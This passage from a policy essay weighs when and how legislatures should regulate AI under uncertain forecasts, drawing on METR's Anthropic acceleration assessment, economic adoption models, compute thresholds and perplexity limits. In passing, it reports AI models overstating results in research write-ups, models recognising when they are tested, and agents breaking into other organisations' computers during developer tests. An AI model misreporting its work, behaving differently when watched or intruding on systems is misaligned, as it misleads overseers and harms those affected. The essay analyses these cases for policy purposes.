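Their expectations also moved back and forth. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved later, to late 2029. It returned to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

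The team revised its forecast because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. By the team's calculation, the assessment implied that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent under even the team's most aggressive model. The team now puts this part of its scenario five months ahead of schedule, although in February it had judged the scenario to be running late.

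These revisions give little reason to trust any single date, but they reflect fairly well on the forecasters, who want a pause in AI development and could have kept the dramatic date throughout 2025. The latest revision still relies heavily on one report, and the different methods they tried gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

### Test scores and paid work

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

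The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built it from freelance projects that clients had paid for, and it measures the share of projects on which an AI agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next models in its table.

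A forecast made in February 2025 by extending the trend in AI coding ability would have been too low a year later. The trend tracks the longest programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs. The best models could then complete tasks of about 50 minutes, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached less than three hours by February 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the actual figure that month at 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT.

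Progress has been slower on tasks whose answers can't be graded automatically. METR (2025) gave an AI agent some of the tasks from its trial with programmers, and the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a harder test, "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

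A benchmark needs a clear question and an answer that can be marked quickly, and much of a researcher's work has neither. An accurate forecast of benchmark scores can therefore still mislead a minister about AI's effect on jobs or laboratories. A minister could just as easily underestimate how useful AI is from a low score. For example, the low score on inventing a method would have been a bad guide to how much the same models were helping the people who ran experiments at Anthropic.

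### Von der Leyen's "next year"

Von der Leyen's remark that people had once expected human-like reasoning only around 2050 was a reasonable summary of older opinion, since the 2016 survey's date for a more demanding milestone was 2061. Nobody can judge whether her own forecast for 2026 is accurate, because neither she nor the Commission has defined human reasoning.

Whether her forecast was right depends on the test. It was right if the test is solving hard mathematics problems that have definite answers. The best agent matched the professional on about two in five freelance projects, which may or may not count as "approach". The models that Epoch tested were nowhere near passing the test of inventing a research method. By any of these tests, 2026 was a better guess than 2050. Her spokesperson's weaker fallback claim, that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, was correct.

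The scientists who asked her to withdraw the forecast called it "unscientific and inaccurate". They described the company heads' predictions as marketing based on profit and ideology rather than "empirical evidence and formal proof", according to the text in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). It was fair to call the forecast unscientific, since the Commission had shown no method. But calling it inaccurate in November 2025 was itself a prediction, because the forecast had more than a year left to run. The scientists proposed no test either.

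Demanding formal proof would rule out every forecast, including a cautious one, because nobody can prove what a technology will do next year. Empirical evidence of rapid progress did exist by then, such as the growing length of programming tasks that AI systems could complete. The scientists could still answer that solving problems is not the same as reasoning as a person does. That is a serious position in philosophy, but budgets and safety rules depend on what the systems can do.

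### Sacks on self-improvement

In August 2025, David Sacks dismissed the prediction of rapid self-improvement, partly because companies kept overtaking one another, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off" (post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). He was right that the lead kept changing, as *AI 2027*'s self-assessment conceded, and no superintelligence had appeared by December 2026.

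His conclusion was stronger than that evidence justified. The best-known version of the warning placed the take-off in 2027, so events up to August 2025 could not have refuted it. Companies can also overtake one another even if AI is speeding up research at all of them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the second point. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from increasing.

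Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour becomes more productive, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour productivity, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the rough figure at ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about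 twelve times.

There are good reasons to be careful with the estimate:

- The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.
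- METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause, but research also uses computers for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster will buy more of that capacity too. Once he counts it, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

Sacks had treated self-improvement as a failed prediction, but even the low estimates include some acceleration. METR's researchers, however, understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). People still direct the work, which is close to Sacks's point that AI needs prompting and checking. He was therefore right about the situation in 2025 but wrong to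 dismiss the warning about self-improvement.

Many specialists who took the warning seriously also misjudged the speed. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's figure and thought others should have believed what company staff had been saying.

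In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration of AI progress then under way. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AI companies have reason to promise investors rapid progress, but also reason not to announce that they have reached one of their own danger thresholds. In early November, Cotra reported, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing dated 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, and that it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

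## When should a state legislate if it cannot trust the forecasts?

Forecasts of AI capability have been wrong in both directions, so a legislature can't safely plan around any one of them. It still has to decide when to act, and putting off the decision usually makes the law late. It can decide without knowing which forecast is right by comparing the harm of legislating too early with the harm of legislating too late.

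### The evidence dilemma

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of AI's risks. The resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI can improve quickly while evidence about its dangers comes in slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government that acts too early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The Collingridge dilemma is closely related but deals less with the damage a bad early rule can do.

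The dilemma is sharper for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence on AI-generated media, so the dilemma barely applies to a law against nudification apps. For dangers that may come from future capabilities, the evidence is mostly modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

AI companies have faced the same dilemma. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a company can drop a safeguard from its next model far more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

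### What is waiting worth?

Economists have studied a similar choice in business. Suppose a firm can build a factory now or decide next year, when it will know more about demand. It can't get its money back if it builds now and demand is weak, so it should want more than a small expected profit before building. The value of waiting is what the firm gains by deciding with better information, minus what it loses by delaying. A law is a little like the factory because it can be hard to undo once companies have spent money complying with it and officials have built careers enforcing it.

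Waiting for better information, such as next year's test results, helps a legislature only if that information could change its decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes the option of a small trial. In the model, a firm that only waits keeps its options open but develops no ability of its own, whereas a trial prepares it better for the later decision. Britain's testing institute is roughly the government equivalent of such a trial.

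Waiting is also riskier if the harm may arrive before the information does. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates this with climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action. Similarly, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that closing a border works best at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least, and may no longer help by the time they know more.

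Delaying AI legislation by a year may improve the evidence less than one would expect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to find dangerous abilities before release. Most of the European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade. Evidence about AI agents improved greatly in summer 2026, but only because agents broke into other organisations' computers.

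### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) offered a first economic model of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

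A planner acting for the whole society should switch a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from the new technology, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up what such a sector permanently loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (*δ*) exceeds the new technology's output. The *g* terms are growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future.

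Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the probability that one is coming, so more sectors should switch to the new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8 per cent. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

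Faster progress in a technology justifies slower adoption when the possible damage is greater than the benefit. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when future benefits grow quickly, a short delay gives up little by comparison. Faster growth justifies faster adoption, as promoters usually conclude, only in sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit.

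In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms do not bear. If separate taxes are impractical, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating AI by how risky its use is, provided the rules change as people learn more.

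A legislator could not simply copy the dates from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because it still depends on a forecast. Its 20 per cent risk figure doubles the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. The model also leaves out rival countries and assumes, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger just by letting time pass. That assumption fits AI badly, because a year without serious harm from one AI system is only weak evidence that a much more capable successor is safe. Real adoption has also been far faster than the model's optimal path. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

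### Speed limits and risk ceilings

Two papers from 2026 examine how a regulator should slow development when it knows less than the companies or when nobody knows enough. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by using a technology more widely from learning by waiting. They recommend capping how far a company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns. Among the rules they consider, this cap gives the best worst-case result, even if the company has private information and cares too little about harm to others. A company that scales more slowly than the cap allows probably does so because caution is valuable, and the public benefits from that caution too.

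The proposed speed limit is also the only such rule that a regulator would never want to abandon later, which matters where governments change every few years. In practice, someone would have to measure the "scale" of an AI system, and the theory assumes a single developer with no foreign rival.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1 per cent and to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take up to 30 months with the permitted delay. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times in that period, which takes at least 17 months if it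 works as well as Gan assumes. If it works less than 57 per cent as well, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also finds an efficient way to use a delay. A company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan. Because its computing power keeps growing, the plan takes up a smaller share, and the rest goes to more safety research. When safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and many experts would put it far lower. Whatever the true figure, a regulator can limit the danger or fix the dates, but has to accept uncertainty about the other.

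### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a legislature might choose between two forecasts that it cannot tell apart. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability, if it arrives, causes harm of 100 once, and that a law in force at the time halves the harm. The legislature has three options:

- **Law now.** It binds from year 1, but it fits badly because nobody has seen the danger yet, and this costs an extra 5.
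- **Law after the evidence.** It fits well but binds only from year 3.
- **Enabling law.** It costs 1 and lets an authority write well-fitted rules that can bind from year 2.

A law that binds "from" a given year takes effect at the end of that year. No option protects anyone during year 1, so that year does not affect the comparison. The figures below are expected losses compared with an ideal law that fits well and binds from year 1. If the capability arrives when the ideal law would have been in force but the chosen one is not, the extra loss is 50.

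Suppose first that the capability has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived. The chance that it arrives in year 2 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because it must not have arrived in year 1. The chance for year 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Passing the law now brings a loss of 5 whatever happens. Passing it after the evidence arrives leaves people unprotected in years 2 and 3, so the expected loss is (0.09 + 0.081) × 50 = 8.55. The enabling law leaves them unprotected only in year 2, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.09 × 50 = 5.5.

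With a 2 per cent yearly chance, the probabilities for years 2 and 3 are 0.0196 and 0.0192. The law passed after the evidence then has an expected loss of (0.0196 + 0.0192) × 50 = 1.94, and the enabling law has an expected loss of 1 + 0.0196 × 50 = 1.98. A legislature that gives both forecasts equal weight averages each law's expected losses under the two forecasts.

| Option | Loss at 10% a year | Loss at 2% a year | Average | Most it can lose against the best choice |
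|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.06 |
| Law after the evidence | 8.55 | 1.94 | 5.25 | 3.55 |
| Enabling law | 5.5 | 1.98 | 3.74 | 0.50 |

The enabling law has the lowest average, although it is not the best choice under either forecast. It does 0.5 worse than a law passed now if the danger is close, and 0.04 worse than a law passed after the evidence if the danger is distant. Each of those two laws is best under one forecast but much worse under the other. A legislator who doesn't want to assign probabilities to the forecasts can use the last column, where the enabling law also does best.

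The enabling law still has the lowest average loss if the legislature does not believe the forecasts equally, as long as it puts between about 1 and 86 per cent of its belief in the 10 per cent forecast. Learning at the start which forecast was right would reduce the average loss only from 3.74 to 3.47. That knowledge would help a legislature that could not choose an enabling law much more, because its lowest average loss would otherwise be 5.

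Other assumptions matter more. If the harm is above about 146 and the other costs stay the same, passing the law now has the lowest average loss, and if the harm is below about 40, waiting does. The enabling law's average loss rises to 6.25, the worst of the three, if the authority writes its rules a year late. The enabling law remains the best option only if the authority has at least about an even chance of acting on time.

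The example leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that the evidence will be good enough by year 3. If the first clear evidence is the harm itself, a law that waits for it comes too late to prevent it.
- The yearly chance stays constant, whereas most warnings about AI describe a danger that increases as models improve.
- It treats a badly fitting law as equally protective and simply more expensive. A law aimed at the wrong systems might protect nobody.
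- It ignores politics. Legislators may refuse to give an authority such broad power, or companies may weaken the rules while it drafts them. A future government could also misuse the power.
- It counts one harm and no benefits, so it cannot show what people lose if a rule keeps useful AI from them.

### The case for acting early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a shortage of evidence is a good reason to pass certain laws now. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Limited evidence may justify postponing a ban on some kind of model, but not postponing a duty to register models, assess risks or report incidents, because those duties produce the evidence. They list 15 such process measures. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only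 the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents by February 2025.

The strongest argument for requiring companies to report is that they hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because opponents may use the documents in court. Companies reported far more about nanomaterials when France required it than when the United States asked them to volunteer the information.

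Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of people who ask for more evidence, because tobacco companies did the same to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen signatories of one prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had business interests in AI that it did not disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the appeal wrong. Casper and colleagues report that the signatories also called for a registry and incident reporting, though they gave regulators no particular role in them. The two groups therefore disagree less than the comparison with tobacco implies.

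Casper and colleagues answer two objections to reporting requirements. The first is that companies may complain about the paperwork, but the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second is that reporting will lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence is supposed to influence law. They say less about another weakness, which is that a company can report a danger accurately and release the model anyway. In the worked example, a reporting duty would make the evidence available sooner but would not by itself halve the harm.

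Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a substantive rule immediately. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti has also called for an international treaty. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in both the United States and Britain.

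Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence, and that leading researchers see no way to control it.

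The worked example gives this view some support, since a large enough harm makes the early law the best choice, but only if the cost of a badly fitting law stays at 5. A ban on superintelligence could deprive people of new medicines and economic growth, and if the cost rises in proportion to the harm, the enabling law is again the best choice. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show that its cost would be much smaller than the harm from the disaster it prevents, after allowing for how likely that disaster is.

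A ban also needs a definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would prohibit. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write Trump's AI plan, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it. He fears that a ban lasting until someone proves it safe would end with governments building it themselves, in one place and under their sole control. Supporters could reply that developers can test a series of weaker systems first, but those safety results may not hold for a much more capable system, which is the reason for wanting a ban.

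### Measures that help in many futures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not want governments to rely on any forecast of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They expect AI to affect society slowly because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then reorganise their work around them. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

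Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their policy proposals, lists four kinds of measure. Some protect institutions such as democracy, some build the technical and political capacity for defence, some help regardless of how AI develops, and some make sense only if people stay in control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor AI's risks and fund research on them, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself.

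They distrust estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe because, unlike car insurers' estimates of accidents, these cannot be calibrated against past cases. On this view, the 2 and 10 per cent in the worked example would be guesses, and the criticism is fair when someone treats such numbers as measurements. But a government still has to decide, and one that relies on resilience is also assuming something about how likely a catastrophe is.

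In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan sums up the advice to policymakers as "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Promoting diffusion conflicts with the advice of Acemoglu and Lensman, who want people to adopt a dangerous technology slowly. Promoting AI's use is sensible if people learn about its risks mainly by using it and can reverse their mistakes, but not if the damage is permanent and increases with the technology's power. Which of these is true probably differs from one use to another, since a school can replace a poor tutoring program far more easily than a country can rebuild its software after attackers have copied it.

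The idea that AI's effects will arrive slowly fits the break-ins of 2026 less well, because they happened during the developers' own tests, before customers had adopted anything. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to office software, but much less time to adapt to dangers that come directly from a developer's laboratory. Resilience would still have helped Hugging Face, since better-protected computers are harder to enter, but it is less convincing as a defence against a system that nobody can control.

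### The case for waiting

Ball expects some form of superintelligence within 20 years and thinks AI-assisted biological weapons are a real threat, yet he is sceptical of regulation. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to an impulse that comes first from the people. This is an argument about legitimacy, so better forecasts would not settle it. But surveys already find broad public support for regulating AI, and democracies have legislated in advance, as Congress did on genetic discrimination.

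A more practical argument for waiting is that technical assumptions change. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls heavy-handed early regulation based on such assumptions "an ineffective recipe for governance". Compute thresholds, for example, became a poorer guide to capability once developers learned to improve models after training. In the meantime, the paper recommends more transparency and stronger regulators, similar to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

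Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* applies the argument for waiting only to superintelligence. Leicht thinks informed policy on superintelligence will be possible only after companies have widely deployed human-level AI, because until then nobody can see what comes next and few politicians will take the subject seriously. In the meantime, Leicht argues, governments should prepare for job losses, spread access to AI more fairly between countries and train officials to understand it.

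Leicht's argument assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and Leicht says it does not hold for people who expect a rapid explosion in capability. That assumption looks less safe since METR found that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Even if the gap lasts years, Leicht expects it to bring mass unemployment, international tension and overwhelmed institutions, and warns that politicians may then pass reckless laws. Governments that wait for clearer knowledge would therefore be legislating under the worst political conditions.

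Lawfare warns that governments that do nothing now about international rules may have to act later under intense time pressure and without trust in one another. For a similar reason, an opinion article published by ArcaMax argues that, before a crisis, Congress should prepare legislation and establish the legal authority to shut down a dangerous system. Legislators who know little about superintelligence could still decide now who would hold that power, what evidence would justify using it, and how a court could stop its misuse.

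## Can a law be written so that it depends less on forecasts?

In the worked example, the enabling law had the lowest average loss because it left the details until people knew more. Legislators can also rely less on forecasts by tying a duty to something measurable, such as the size of a training run, or by making the law easier to correct later. None of these approaches removes the guesswork completely, and a wrong guess is much harder to fix under some than under others.

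### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how capable the model will be. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use a compute threshold, but the two laws differ in more than the number they set.

| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations |
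| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes a systemic risk, and the developer can contest this | The model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| A dangerous model below it | The Commission can add the model by decision | The model is not a frontier model |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the governments object | The legislature, by passing a new law |

A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. Finally, it must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model that crosses the state's threshold.

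Choosing a computation threshold means making a forecast. Legislators who pick 10²⁶ assume that models below it will not be dangerous enough to cover for as long as the law lasts. But better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains. Suppose, for illustration, that they need a third as much each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ calculations in late 2023, when Biden's order used that figure, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both the EU's threshold and California's. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year.

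Something like this has happened at Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says this figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a developer can release in California a model that advances the frontier without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company would not have to.

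David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made the opposite complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, which set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. In October he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). In November he added that the leading models used about 100 times as much computation as the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate of that gap may be too high, since Kaplan wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation behind Claude.

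Sacks and Kaplan can both be right, because a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models as software improves and covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper. A legislature worried about danger would have to lower the threshold over time, while one that wanted to regulate only the biggest developers would have to raise it. A revenue test like California's exempts small companies from the strictest duties, including any that have a dangerous model.

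The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than California can. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Parliament and the governments normally have three months to object. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency change California's threshold. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Commission can also apply the rules for models above the threshold to a single model below it. This is probably the better answer to Kaplan's figures, because it doesn't depend on finding a new threshold that will last.

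### Capability triggers

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model can do a specified dangerous thing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies use such triggers in their own safety frameworks. Companies specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and then test models for them. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model helps.

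A trigger tied to a specific ability needs no date, since it works the same way whether the ability appears in 2027 or 2040. SB 53 uses this idea but requires large developers to define, in their published frameworks, their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

A model that fails a hard test is probably safe in that respect, but once models pass every available test, the results no longer show how far their abilities go. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this happening to the tests that developers and outside evaluators had used as evidence that models were below dangerous levels. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review of one Anthropic release, agreed with the safety level the company had chosen but judged that its process for choosing was "breaking down". A law can allow for this by requiring safeguards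 unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Several companies took this approach voluntarily in 2025 for biological weapons.

Legislators can also define the trigger by the size of the harm. Anthropic's draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The break-ins of summer 2026 fell far below both figures, so an official would have had to argue that they were signs of a much greater threat.

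The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than setting a fixed level. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, and nobody has to predict how fast that will happen. But a model can fall below the standard when newer models overtake it, even though it is no safer than before.

### Limits measured by perplexity

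In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that lies between computation and tests of particular abilities. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct option a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

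On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity has one clear advantage over computation as a measure for such limits, because it improves when better software makes training more efficient, while a count of calculations does not reflect that gain.

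A perplexity limit also does not require anyone to predict when a company will reach it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits trend lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Suppose regulators had set a limit 0.1 below the best model's score on this scale. OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to reach it at the old pace, but would take less than eight months at the new one. A law set to take effect on a date predicted from the old trend would have been years late. The acceleration is less certain than the two figures suggest, because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small set of text from its own code.

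Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own scores in reply, agreed that loss is useful for research and can help forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. As the basis for a limit, it had three drawbacks:

- It misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
- It is easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would want its score to look worse, and poor scores are easier to produce than good ones.
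- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where the limit could not reach them.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity score despite being released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have reflected almost none of the progress in between. Mowshowitz also noted that companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into different units and train on different data, but still considered the measure highly useful.

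Setting a perplexity limit would still require a forecast, because somebody has to decide which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Perplexity therefore works better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the sole test of whether a company may continue.

### Duties that wait for standards

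A law can also delay a duty until the means of complying with it exist. The European Commission's first version of the Digital Omnibus would have started duties for AI in areas such as hiring six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready. Lawmakers then don't have to guess how long the technical work will take. But this gives control of the date to the people who do that work, and the committees that write the standards can include companies that would rather not have the duty.

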